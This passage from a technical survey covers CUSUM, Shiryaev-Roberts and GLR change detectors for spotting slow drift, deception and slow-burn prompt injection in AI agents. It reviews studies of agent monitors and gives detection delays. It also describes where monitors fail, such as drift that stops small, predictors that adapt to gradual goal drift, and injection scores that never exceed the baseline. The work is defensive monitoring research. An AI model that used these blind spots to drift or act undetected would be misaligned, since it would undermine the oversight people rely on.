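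When k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166. With no change, the average score is 0, so d is −0.5 and the formula gives an ARL of 938. After a shift of one standard deviation, d is +0.5 and the delay is about 10 steps. After a shift of half a standard deviation, d is zero and the delay is 6.166², or 38 steps.

An operator who cares more about small shifts can halve the allowance and raise the threshold to keep the same ARL.

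| Shift, in standard deviations | Steps to alarm, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | Steps to alarm, k = 0.25 and h = 8.46 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ARL) | 938 | 938 |
| 0.25 | 142 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 31 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |

With the smaller allowance, CUSUM detects the half-size shift seven steps sooner and the full-size shift about two steps later. This is probably a good trade-off for slow misbehaviour. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), an R package, computes such detection delays numerically, including for an average that drifts steadily.

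These delays all assume the sum is zero when the change occurs. This is the worst case for a CUSUM, because the sum can't be negative and a positive sum would bring the alarm forward.

Siegmund's formula needs normal, independent scores. Wang and Xie explain a cruder guarantee that needs only independence and a correct log-likelihood ratio. Under normal behaviour, the likelihood ratio (not its logarithm) has an expected value of exactly 1. The chance that the sum climbs from zero to h before it next falls back is therefore at most e^(−h). A false alarm thus takes at least e^h such attempts on average, and each attempt lasts at least one step, so the ARL is at least e^h. With h = 5, this guarantees an ARL of only 148 steps, while the true ARL is over 900. The gap is much wider with rare flags. The threshold of 4.50 guarantees an ARL of 90 sessions, while the true ARL is about 6,700. An operator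 who sets the threshold from this bound will get fewer false alarms than planned but will detect real changes later.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed the CUSUM as a practical rule and did not show that it was optimal. By Lorden's standard, the best rule has the shortest worst-case delay among rules with an ARL of at least γ. This delay is the average for the least favourable change-point and the least favourable observations before it.

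Lorden proved that the CUSUM meets this standard in the limit, as γ grows without bound. The worst-case delay then approaches ln γ divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and no rule can do better to that order of approximation. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes the method behind the proof, which treats a change detector as a collection of one-sided tests. A new test starts at every observation and can only declare drift, and the detector raises its alarm as soon as any test does so. If each test has at most a 1 in γ chance of ever declaring drift falsely, the detector's ARL is at least γ.

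The limit predicts how delay grows with the ARL more accurately than it predicts any particular delay. For an ARL of 938 and a shift of one standard deviation, the formula gives about 14 steps, while the CUSUM takes 10. But the formula implies that making the ARL ten times as long adds 4.6 steps to the delay, and Siegmund's approximation gives the same increase.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of all rules whose ARL is at least as long. This holds for any ARL, not only in the limit as the ARL grows.

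Both theorems assume that observations are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it, and that the change happens all at once. An agent's log rarely meets these conditions. Steps within a session depend on each other, nobody knows in advance what a drifting agent's scores will look like, and gradual drift has no single distribution after the change. The theorems are a good reason to try a CUSUM first, but they do not guarantee that it is the best detector for an agent.

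Dependence is the easiest of these problems to handle in theory. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), T. L. Lai showed in 1998 that the CUSUM remains optimal in the limit for dependent data if each log-likelihood ratio uses the probability of the observation given everything before it. Xie proposes this setting for language-model streams. It requires a model of how each score depends on the previous ones before the change and another for after the change, but no post-change model exists for agents.

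Researchers also disagree about how to measure delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that Lorden's measure is arguably too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst possible history as well as the worst change-point. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, uses a measure that leads to a different detector. It still assumes the worst change-point but averages over the histories that have not yet caused an alarm.

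### Shiryaev-Roberts and EWMA

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for all possible change-points, while the CUSUM uses only the best-supported one. Its statistic starts at zero and follows the rule R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × L_t, where L_t is the likelihood ratio of the latest observation. Under normal behaviour, the statistic grows by exactly 1 per step on average, so a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000.

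The procedure's delay under Pollak's measure stays within a constant of the best possible as the ARL grows. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that each detector is optimal under its own criterion. The CUSUM has the shorter worst-case delay, while Shiryaev-Roberts has the shorter delay when the delays for every possible change-point are summed and divided by the ARL. The second criterion favours changes that arrive late in a long watch, which is a reason to consider Shiryaev-Roberts, since an agent may run for months before it drifts. But the choice of detector matters less than the choice of score, and the CUSUM is easier to explain to a reviewer.

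An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is simpler than the sequential probability ratio test or CUSUM. It updates an average with each new score z_t by the rule E_t = (1 − λ)E_{t−1} + λz_t and raises an alarm when the average passes a limit. With λ = 0.1, a score loses about 90% of its weight after 22 steps. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.23 on a normal stream, so a limit of 2.8 standard deviations is about 0.64.

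The EWMA formula does not include an assumed shift size, although the choice of λ plays a similar role to the CUSUM's allowance. A small λ suits small, lasting shifts, and a large λ suits sudden jumps. An EWMA and a CUSUM tuned for the same shift usually have similar detection delays. However, an EWMA can be well below zero when the change arrives and then has to climb back, whereas a CUSUM resets to zero whenever it would go negative. A persistent shift of 0.5 would also raise the EWMA only to 0.5 on average, so it would need random variation to cross the limit of 0.64.

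### When the assumed drift is wrong

The operator has to assume a distribution for the drifting agent's scores, and the assumption will be wrong. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (Wu and Yang, 2016) shows that the guarantee on false alarms, a lower bound on the ARL, still holds, because false alarms depend only on how the scores behave before the change.

Assuming the wrong drift does lengthen the detection delay. In Wu and Yang's analysis, the sum climbs at a rate equal to the divergence of the true drift from normal behaviour, minus the divergence of the true drift from the assumed one. They simulated pairs of measurements whose correlation rises from 0 to 0.5. The rate is 0.144 per observation for a detector that assumes the right correlation, 0.135 for one that assumes 0.4 and 0.113 for one that assumes 0.3. For high thresholds, the delay is therefore only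 about 7% longer when the detector assumes 0.4 and 27% longer when it assumes 0.3.

If the true drift is more like normal behaviour than like the assumed drift, the rate becomes negative, and the sum tends to fall even after the change. For normally distributed scores, this happens when the true shift is less than half the assumed one. A CUSUM still raises an alarm eventually, because it keeps restarting from zero until a run of high scores carries it over the threshold. Wu and Yang's conclusion that the average delay is infinite therefore holds for a single sum that never resets, but not for a CUSUM. Zhou and colleagues correctly describe the CUSUM's delay as growing as a power of the ARL instead of with its logarithm. Siegmund's approximation shows the size of this effect for a CUSUM with k = 0.5.

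| True shift | Average step of the sum after the change | Delay with an ARL of 938 | Delay with an ARL of 9,380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 38 | 71 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 142 | 507 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds five steps to the detection delay if the shift is as large as expected, but 365 steps if it is a quarter of that size. An operator who raises the threshold because there are too many alarms may therefore lose the ability to find small shifts, while seeing almost no change in tests with large ones.

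Simple counters have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that every counter that never goes below zero is a CUSUM for some particular change, whether or not its designer had one in mind. If failures normally occur 5% of the time, a counter that adds 1 for each failure and subtracts 1 for each success is the ideal detector for a rise to 95%. After a rise to 25%, that counter still falls on average. The log-likelihood ratio for a rise to 25% gives a failure about seven times the weight of a success, and a counter with weights of +7 and −1 detects the change in 41 uses when the average time to a false alarm is about 160,000 uses. The equal-weight counter takes 5.7 times as long. The same arithmetic applies when an operator scores an agent by adding a point for each suspicious session and removing one for each clean session.

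Zhou and colleagues show that when the operator knows only a range for the drift, tuning the detector to the smallest change in that range gives the best worst-case performance at high thresholds. The earlier comparison of allowances supports this, since the smaller allowance performed only slightly worse on large shifts.

An error in the baseline is more dangerous because it affects false alarms. Suppose the true average of ordinary scores is a tenth of a standard deviation higher than the operator believes. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the ARL falls from 938 to about 415. A baseline estimated from 100 independent scores is typically off by that much. If the true average is lower than believed by the same amount, the ARL rises to about 2,260, but detection takes longer. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) tested a CUSUM on yes-or-no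 data with the rates before and after the change both set 0.1 too high. For example, one CUSUM was designed for a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 when the true rise was from 0.3 to 0.6. In every case it was substantially slower than a method that estimates the normal rate as it goes. E-detectors, discussed later, replace the known baseline with weaker assumptions.

Another option is to learn the log-likelihood ratio from examples. *DeepLLR-CUSUM* trains a small neural network to estimate it and feeds the estimates into a CUSUM. On hourly network data and artificial shifts, the learned version took 1.2 to 1.3 observations to detect a change, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for a CUSUM that assumed normal distributions. The gain is small, and the changes were easy to find. In the same study, a CUSUM on the errors of a network that predicts the next value took 28 to 55 observations. But learning the ratio directly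 requires examples of the change, and an operator is unlikely to have many examples of an agent slowly becoming deceptive.

### A CUSUM on prompts

Two studies from 2026 apply a CUSUM to language-model data, one to detect attacks hidden in a user's prompt and the other to detect malfunctions in an agent's run. Both reset the sum to zero for each new prompt or run, so nothing accumulates from one day to the next. Neither study tests slow deception, but they do provide evidence on whether adding up scores helps with this kind of data.

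*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector for adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker's software appends to a harmful request to make the model comply. Older suffixes were gibberish and easy to spot, but newer ones read fairly naturally. The detector measures the entropy of the model's prediction at each token, meaning how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It standardises each value against those from the fixed system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model), using medians to limit the effect of a few extreme values, and then runs a CUSUM over the user's text.

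For each of six open models, the test set had 1,012 attack prompts from five families and 1,012 harmless prompts. The researchers chose harmless prompts whose overall improbability matched that of the fluent attacks, so a simple check for odd text did no better than guessing. They compared the CUSUM with the best detector that looks for improbable text within a window of up to 20 tokens. They mainly measured F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The CUSUM scored between 0.77 and 0.85, and the best window detector scored between 0.74 and 0.83. The largest gain was on LLaMA-2-7B, from 0.74 to 0.82, and the two were nearly tied on Vicuna-7B.

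A further comparison on LLaMA-2-7B separates the effect of accumulation from the effect of the score. With entropy as the score, a CUSUM reached an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for a threshold on single tokens. With the improbability of each token as the score, the CUSUM reached 0.87 and the threshold 0.73. Accumulation therefore added 12 to 14 points, while changing the score within the CUSUM added about 6. In the study of made-up passages described earlier, most of the gain came from the score. The difference is plausible because a suffix shifts many tokens by a modest amount, which a CUSUM is designed to detect. On LLaMA-2-7B, no attack prompt triggered an alarm before the suffix began, but about a fifth of all the prompts that triggered one were harmless.

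Alshaalan and Rodrigues state that their score is not a log-likelihood ratio and that successive tokens are strongly dependent, so the optimality theorems don't apply. Their main setting has no allowance, which works for a short prompt but would be a poor choice for continuous monitoring. Without an allowance, the sum doesn't tend to fall during normal operation, so the threshold has to be much higher. For independent, normally distributed scores and an ARL of 938, Siegmund's approximation gives a threshold of about 29.5, and a shift of one standard deviation then takes 30 steps to detect instead of 10. An allowance of −0.5 gave better F1 scores on all six models, but on a continuous stream it would make the sum climb during normal operation until it raised a false alarm.

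### A CUSUM on agent runs

Dubey's August 2026 study is closer to the monitoring problem here, because its data are the steps taken by working agents. It covers 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks, with three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most tests, Dubey injected failures such as loops, series of tool errors, changes of goal or corrupted documents at a known step.

The monitor splits each step into three channels, covering the content of the output, the model's uncertainty and the action taken. For each channel, a small recurrent network trained on healthy runs predicts the next step, and the size of its error is the surprise. The monitor standardises the surprise, subtracts an allowance and adds the result to that channel's own CUSUM. The alarm depends on the largest of the three sums. Averaging the channels would weaken a signal in the uncertainty channel, which has only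 four of the 43 or more numbers that describe a step. Keeping the channels separate mattered more than the choice of network. When Dubey gave a different type of network the same separate sums, it outperformed the original.

Dubey sets the threshold on held-out healthy runs so that about 5% of them would raise an alarm. This is a false-alarm rate per run, not an ARL, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those for a continuous stream.

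Detection varied widely with the type of failure and the set of runs.

| Injected failure | Share detected, across sets of runs |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% on four of five sets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

Accumulating evidence helped more the longer the run continued after the failure began. Dubey compared the accumulating monitor with one that scores each step separately, using 1,002 runs with injected failures. The accumulating monitor detected 9 percentage points more of the failures when three or fewer steps followed the onset, 14 points more with four to eight steps, and 40 points more with nine or more. CUSUM theory predicts this pattern, which is encouraging for detecting slow changes that leave long records.

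The monitor was also tested on 1,882 recorded runs from another project's benchmark, AFTraj-2K. It ranked failed runs above healthy ones reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at the 5% false-alarm setting it detected only 4.8% of the failures. Most of those failures provided little evidence to add up, because 61% of the runs ended within three steps of the onset. When at least nine steps remained, the monitor detected 51% of failures, compared with 17% for the step-by-step monitor.

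Simple checks did better than the CUSUM monitor on failures where there is a definite right answer. One such check recomputes an agent's reported total from the results its tools returned. On the same runs, which included 63 healthy ones, these checks caught 60% of failures with no false alarms, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Operators should check reports directly when they can and use the CUSUM for behaviour that no single check covers.

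The monitor caught most abrupt changes of goal, but every monitor Dubey tested that relies on surprise at each step missed slow goal drift. The predictor adapts to a slow drift, so each step produces almost no surprise for the CUSUM to add up. Only a measure of how consistent the agent's behaviour was over the whole run detected the drift, and it did so weakly.

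## Detecting drift that arrives a little at a time

Dubey's monitor missed slow goal drift because its predictor adapted to the drift. A fixed baseline avoids that problem, but a CUSUM still takes much longer to detect slow drift than the theory of sudden changes suggests. In that theory, the expected delay is roughly the logarithm of the ARL divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This formula assumes that every observation after the change carries the same amount of evidence on average, but the first observations after a gradual change begins carry almost none.

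Suppose an agent's average suspicion score rises to one standard deviation above normal. If it jumps there at once, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises an alarm after about 10 steps. If it rises by 0.01 standard deviations per step, it is only 0.1 standard deviations above normal after 10 steps and takes 100 steps to reach one.

### Delay on a ramp

Let the average standardised score rise by s at each step after the change, so that after n steps it is s × n. To keep the algebra simple, ignore the random variation around that average. The CUSUM subtracts k from each score, so the sum stays at zero until s × n exceeds k, which takes k/s steps. After that, the steps add roughly s, 2s, 3s and so on. After m of these steps the sum is about s × m²/2, and it reaches the threshold h when m = √(2h/s). The whole delay is

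k/s + √(2h/s).

Both detectors below have an ARL of about 938.

| Rise per step, in standard deviations | Steps to alarm, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | Steps to alarm, k = 0.25 and h = 8.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 66 |
| 0.001 | 600 | 380 |

On the slowest ramp, the detector with the larger allowance takes 600 steps to detect the drift, and 500 of those pass before the average exceeds the allowance. Halving the allowance cuts this to 250, while the higher threshold adds only about 30 steps. However, the detector with the smaller allowance takes two steps longer to detect a jump of one standard deviation.

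The formula exaggerates the gain because real scores vary, and a run of high ones can push the sum over the threshold early. Even with no drift, a detector with an ARL of 938 has nearly an even chance of raising an alarm within 600 steps. A rough calculation from Siegmund's approximation, using the expected time to an alarm at each point on the ramp, gives delays of about 230 and 200 steps on the slowest ramp. The true delays are probably somewhat longer, because the calculation ignores the time the sum takes to respond. After 200 to 230 steps, the average has moved by only about 0.2 standard deviations, so a reviewer who checks the log after an alarm may find very little.

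Raising the threshold adds little delay if the drift keeps growing. With k = 0.5, making false alarms ten times rarer requires a threshold of about 7.3. On the ramp of 0.01 per step, this adds about 7 steps to the noise-free delay of 82. The same change added 365 steps for a shift that stayed at a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Dating the start

The last reset of a CUSUM is a poor guide to when gradual drift began. Without noise, the sum stays at zero for k/s steps after the drift starts. With k = 0.5, the last reset is therefore 50 steps late on the ramp of 0.01 and 500 steps late on the ramp of 0.001. A reviewer looking for the first signs of misbehaviour should start reading well before the estimated change-point.

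*A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) argues that models that assume sudden change can misdate a gradual change, or miss it if they update their estimates of the process while looking for it. It proposes a Bayesian model that uses change-points to mark the beginning and end of a gradual change and infers how the process changes in between. In the paper's own tests on gradual changes, this model was faster and more accurate than comparable change-point methods.

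### The shortest possible delay

In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) extended the theory to changes that continue to develop after they begin. They add up the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the post-change and pre-change distributions of each observation since the change. As the average run length to false alarm (ARL) grows, the shortest achievable detection delay approaches the number of steps this total takes to reach the logarithm of the ARL.

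For normally distributed scores on a ramp, step n contributes (s × n)²/2, so the total after n steps is about s²n³/6. The shortest delay is roughly the cube root of 6 ln(ARL)/s². If the ramp is ten times slower, this delay becomes 4.6 times as long, while the wait of k/s in an ordinary CUSUM becomes ten times as long. The gap between the delay of a CUSUM with a fixed allowance and the shortest delay therefore grows as the drift gets slower. Like Lorden's limit for sudden jumps, this result is more useful for estimating how delays scale than for predicting any particular delay.

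A detector built for a known ramp can reach the limit, but it cannot use the simple CUSUM recursion, which requires each observation to count the same for every possible starting point. On a ramp, a drift that started earlier should be larger by now, so the same observation counts differently for each starting point. Liang and colleagues give an example with exponential growth in which the first three observations are 1, 0 and 10. After two observations, the best-supported starting point is the second observation. After the third, it moves back to the first, and a detector that had kept only the best total would already have discarded the total for that starting point.

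Their solution is to recompute the totals for all starting points within a recent window. Setting the threshold at the logarithm of the desired ARL guarantees this ARL for a window of any length, but the detector approaches the limit only if the window is longer than the expected delay. This version also needs the exact course of the drift, which an operator won't know.

### Several CUSUMs at once

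The simplest way to cover both slow and sudden changes is to run several CUSUMs on the same stream with different allowances and raise an alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. Each extra CUSUM requires one addition and one comparison per step. But each adds false alarms, so the operator has to raise all the thresholds to keep the same overall ARL.

Suppose the operator runs two detectors, one with an allowance of 0.5 and one with an allowance of 0.1, and sets each threshold for an ARL of about 1,876 steps. Together, the detectors raise at most about one false alarm per 938 steps. The actual rate is lower because both detectors use the same scores, so their false alarms often coincide.

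| Detector | Jump of one standard deviation | Ramp of 0.01 per step | Ramp of 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, h = 5 | 10 | 82 | 600 |
| k = 0.25, h = 8.46 | 12 | 66 | 380 |
| Pair: k = 0.5, h = 5.69 and k = 0.1, h = 17.55 | 12 | 69 | 287 |

The pair roughly matches the single CUSUM with k = 0.25 on the jump and the faster ramp, but beats it on the slowest ramp. The ramp columns again ignore noise, which narrows the differences. Pairing k = 0.5 with k = 0.25 would gain much less, because those two detectors respond to nearly the same changes.

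In *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) compared sets of 10 and 20 CUSUMs with a detector that covers every shift size at once. All had an ARL of one million and had to detect a sudden jump. The set of 10 was slightly faster than the all-sizes detector when the true shift matched one of its assumed sizes, but could be substantially slower when the shift fell between them. With 20 CUSUMs, the differences were small except for shifts smaller or larger than any in the set. For monitoring slow drift, including a very small allowance is therefore probably more important than spacing the others closely.

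### The generalised likelihood ratio

A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) detector tests for shifts of every size at once. For each possible starting point, it finds the shift size that best fits the scores since then and computes the log-likelihood ratio for that size. It raises an alarm when the largest of these ratios crosses the threshold.

For standardised normal scores, the GLR statistic can be computed by adding up the last w scores and dividing by √w, for every window length w. This gives a standardised score for each window, and the statistic is half the square of the largest one. A short window picks up a sudden jump, while a long one picks up a small shift that has lasted.

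The GLR assumes a flat shift, but it works well on a ramp. Without noise, the best window covers the latest two-thirds of the drift and collects eight-ninths of the evidence that a detector designed for the exact ramp would collect. Because the evidence grows with the cube of the time since the drift began, losing a ninth of it lengthens the delay by only about 4%. An operator therefore has little to gain from modelling the exact course of a steady drift.

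The difficulty is computation, since every step of the log adds another possible starting point for the drift. A common solution is to look back only w steps. Wang and Xie give the minimum window as the logarithm of the ARL divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the smallest shift of interest. For an ARL of 938 and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the minimum is about 219 steps. The work per step is proportional to w for simple distributions such as the normal, and to at least w² in general.

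Romano and colleagues' algorithm, FOCuS, avoids the window by deleting starting points that can never again give the highest ratio for any shift size, which most cannot. The number of starting points it keeps grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length and averages less than 15 after a million observations. A version that also estimates the normal average can process a million observations in under a second on an ordinary computer. Ward, Romano and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* that the same pruning works for other one-parameter distributions, including those for counts of tool calls and yes-or-no flags. A GLR is therefore fast enough for most agent logs, and it takes negligible computation compared with a language model that scores each step.

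A GLR searches over every window, so it is more likely to produce a high value by chance and needs a higher threshold than a single CUSUM to limit false alarms. This is why the set of 10 CUSUMs performed slightly better when one of its assumed sizes was exactly right.

### Mixtures and running estimates

A detector can average the evidence over several shift sizes instead of looking for the best-fitting one. *Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* (2018) describes maximising and averaging as the two conventional ways to deal with an unknown shift. For example, a detector can run a Shiryaev-Roberts statistic for each size and take their weighted average.

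The weighted average keeps the ARL guarantee of a single Shiryaev-Roberts statistic at the same threshold, here 1,000, for any number of shift sizes, as long as the operator knows the distribution under normal behaviour. But it lengthens the detection delay. With four equally weighted sizes, if only the statistic for the correct size responds, it has to reach 4,000 instead of 1,000. This requires extra evidence of ln 4, or about 1.4, which takes about 3 more steps to accumulate at a shift of one standard deviation and about 44 more at a quarter of a standard deviation.

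The computation per step depends only on the number of shift sizes. *E-detectors* (2022) shows that this also holds for mixtures that do not require a fully known normal distribution.

A third approach estimates the shift from recent scores and uses the estimate in the next CUSUM update. *Nonanticipating estimation applied to sequential analysis and changepoint detection* reports that these detectors have delays nearly as short as those of mixtures. On a ramp, the estimate lags behind the true shift, but the loss of evidence is limited. For normal scores, an estimate of half the true shift still yields three-quarters of the available evidence.

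### Drift that stops early

All these methods work better when the drift keeps growing. If the drift stops at a tenth of a standard deviation, the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 415 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 938 steps to raise a false alarm on a healthy agent. Alarms are only a little over twice as frequent on the drifting agent, so a single alarm is weak evidence of drift.

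A CUSUM tuned to this shift, with k = 0.05 and the same ARL, takes about 235 steps to detect it. But it needs a far more accurate baseline, because the typical error in a baseline estimated from 100 independent scores is as large as the drift. Reducing that error to a fifth takes about 2,500 scores. With a less accurate baseline, an agent could stay at this level indefinitely without giving the operator a reliable sign of drift.

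Drift that fades is also difficult to detect. Liang and colleagues show that if the divergence at each step shrinks in inverse proportion to the time since the change, evidence accumulates only logarithmically, and even the best sequential tests perform very badly. If the divergence shrinks more slowly, enough evidence still accumulates to detect the change.

A CUSUM of the scores picks up only shifts in their average, so it can also miss a change that mainly affects their spread. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* reports a separation of 0.40 from the shift in the averages of the raw measurements alone, and 3.5 when the calculation included changes in spread and shape. An operator who expects an agent's behaviour to become more erratic could run another CUSUM on the squared distance of each score from their usual average.

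### Slow-burn prompt injection

Accumulation also needs a score that differs at least slightly between harmful and harmless steps. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested this on prompt injection, in which an outsider's text redirects an agent. In a slow-burn attack, the outsider spreads the instructions over a run so that no single piece of text reaches the alarm level.

Corll used a fixed detector that scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.50. A CUSUM added up the scores after subtracting the median score of harmless runs, about 0.43 to 0.45, from each. A slow-burn attack that stays below the alarm threshold therefore adds to the sum only when its scores exceed that median, so repeated scores of 0.42 add nothing.

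On 9 attacks that were not spread out and 40 harmless runs, the CUSUM reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.83 for the highest score in each run. The difference could be due to chance, as one would expect when a single piece of text already stands out.

For slow-burn attacks on code-repository tasks, Corll measured how much the added text raised each statistic, using four attack runs and six harmless runs with the same number of insertions. The rise in the CUSUM separated attack runs from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.71, while the rise in the highest score did no better than guessing, at 0.42. This suggests that the CUSUM picked up something spread across the run. But the evidence is limited, because the four attack runs cover only three tasks and the CUSUM rose more in two of the harmless runs than in three of the attack runs.

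The result also did not hold on a wider set of tasks, such as handling files. There the detector scored almost every action near 0.42, whether harmful or not. The attack text added nothing to the CUSUM in all three attack runs, and the AUROC fell to 0.17. Corll tried allowances from 0.25 to 0.50 and found none that helped. It follows from the arithmetic that accumulation amplifies a weak signal but can't create one. The positive result is too small to establish how often accumulation helps.

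Adding more runs of the same tasks would not have fixed the sample size. Corll points out that running four models on the same three tasks gives 12 runs but only three independent tasks, because the runs share the same structure. An operator who tests a drift detector should also measure sample size by the number of independent tasks.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* reports another negative result. In a replay that treated each whole session as one item in the stream, the best detector found the change only 6.7% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A simple threshold on a different score caught 11 of 18 drifting dialogues on one model and 16 of 18 on another, but it also flagged 6 of 12 and 3 of 12 stable dialogues.

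### Weak deviations from the user's task

A better score may compare each step with what the user asked for. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a monitor called RGE that measures how far an agent has moved from its authorised role, goal and evidence. A language model reads each step and fills in a fixed form, and set formulas turn the answers into a deviation score. At each step, the monitor keeps 85% of its previous sum and adds the new deviation. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches 0.65. A single deviation of 0.75 also triggers an alarm, as do several other rules.

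The sum loses 15% at each step, so under a constant deviation it levels off at that deviation divided by 0.15. A constant deviation below 0.0975 therefore never brings the sum to the threshold, however long it lasts. After 10 steps, a deviation keeps only about a fifth of its original weight in the sum.

He and colleagues tested RGE on 248 runs of desktop tasks, financial questions and clinical database queries. Eighty were ordinary, and 81 left the user's task at a known step. In the other 87, the agent appeared to make progress but relied on weak evidence, left required work undone or continued after the task was finished. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B reading the steps, the F1 score for the runs that left the task was above 0.93 in all three areas. RGE raised an alarm on at most 1 in 24 ordinary runs in any area.

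These figures support the choice of score more than the decision to accumulate it. With Qwen3.5-9B, the alarm came on average less than one step after the agent left the task, and in the clinical runs it always came at the step where the agent left. In one example, the deviation went from 0 to 0.93 in a single step, which is enough for an alarm without any accumulation. The changes were sudden, even though each step could look reasonable by itself.

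Runs in which the agent only appears to make progress are a better test of accumulation. In one, an agent that had already set the volume kept making needless checks. Deviations of 0.47 and 0.38 brought the sum to 0.78 and raised an alarm. In a financial task, deviations of 0.33 and 0.35 brought the sum to 0.64, about 0.01 short of the alarm threshold, so the monitor missed the failure. With GPT-4o, RGE caught 30 of 31 such runs in desktop tasks but only 1 of 26 in financial tasks and 1 of 30 in clinical ones.

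He and colleagues attribute the gap to the evidence available to the monitor. A desktop shows when a setting has changed, whereas an agent that only reads documents leaves no clear sign that its work is complete. They argue that changing the threshold can't supply this missing evidence, but their results suggest that it can still help somewhat. Lowering the monitor's thresholds by 40% raised the F1 score for these failures in clinical tasks from 0.18 to 0.42 with Qwen3.5-9B, with no false alarms on the 30 ordinary clinical runs.

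The longest of the 248 runs had 18 steps, so a ramp of 0.01 standard deviations per step would have moved the average by less than 0.2 standard deviations. RGE's scores may be useful for a slower detector, but the study doesn't test drift over hundreds of steps or many sessions. Reading each step also takes about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, which would add up quickly in continuous monitoring.

### Harm without drift

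Some harmful sequences contain no drift to detect. For example, an agent may read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to someone outside the company. Each action is common in ordinary work, so all three can have normal scores and a normal total. The harm comes from the order of the actions and from what the file contained.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) addresses gradual drift by recording the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn this record into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. The method then estimates how often agents move between levels and calculates the probability of a violation within the next few steps. It uses a Markov chain, so the probabilities depend only on the current level. Unlike a CUSUM, it doesn't look for a departure from a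 baseline.

The experiment used 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, 285 to estimate the probabilities and 72 for testing. The monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A language model judging one step at a time caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. When it was given the three most recent actions, those figures rose to 57.9% and 47.1%.

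Most of this performance could come from knowing the type of task. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 system-administration and debugging runs did. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, without reading any of the steps, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), about the same as the monitor. The comparison with the language-model judge is also uneven, because the monitor knew the type of task and used the same risk levels that defined a violation.

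Those labels are also coarse. They record that an agent sent an email after accessing sensitive data, but not whether it removed the sensitive parts first, so some of the violations may have been harmless. For a known dangerous combination like this one, an operator can use a fixed rule. Once the agent has opened a confidential file, the rule holds any external email until someone has checked what the email contains.

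## Controlling false alarms when normal behaviour has no known distribution

The average run length (ARL) of a CUSUM depends on the distribution of ordinary scores, which operators rarely know. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the ARL is 938 sessions if the standardised scores are Gaussian. But suppose the scores come from a monitor that flags 2% of an agent's ordinary sessions. A clean session then has a standardised score of −0.14 and a flagged one +7. Each flag adds 6.5 to the sum, which is enough to set off an alarm by itself, so the ARL is only 50 sessions.

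Correlation between successive scores similarly increases false alarms. If bell-shaped scores have a correlation of 0.5 from one step to the next, halving with each further step, a rough calculation gives the same CUSUM an ARL of about 100.

A chart can also raise fewer false alarms than intended, which slows detection. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) tested several charts with a target average run length (ARL) of 200. On right-skewed data, the ARL was well above the target for the conventional CUSUM and for two nonparametric charts, a type meant to work without a known distribution. On left-skewed data, the ARLs of those two nonparametric charts became extremely short.

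The threshold can be set from the agent's own history. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) does this with a block bootstrap, which builds artificial series from blocks of consecutive ordinary observations and so keeps much of their correlation. It then runs the CUSUM on these series and adjusts the threshold until the average time to a false alarm (ARL) matches the target. This method needs a long history, and it estimates the ARL without guaranteeing it.

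E-processes give a guarantee from a weaker claim about ordinary scores, such as an upper limit on their average.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

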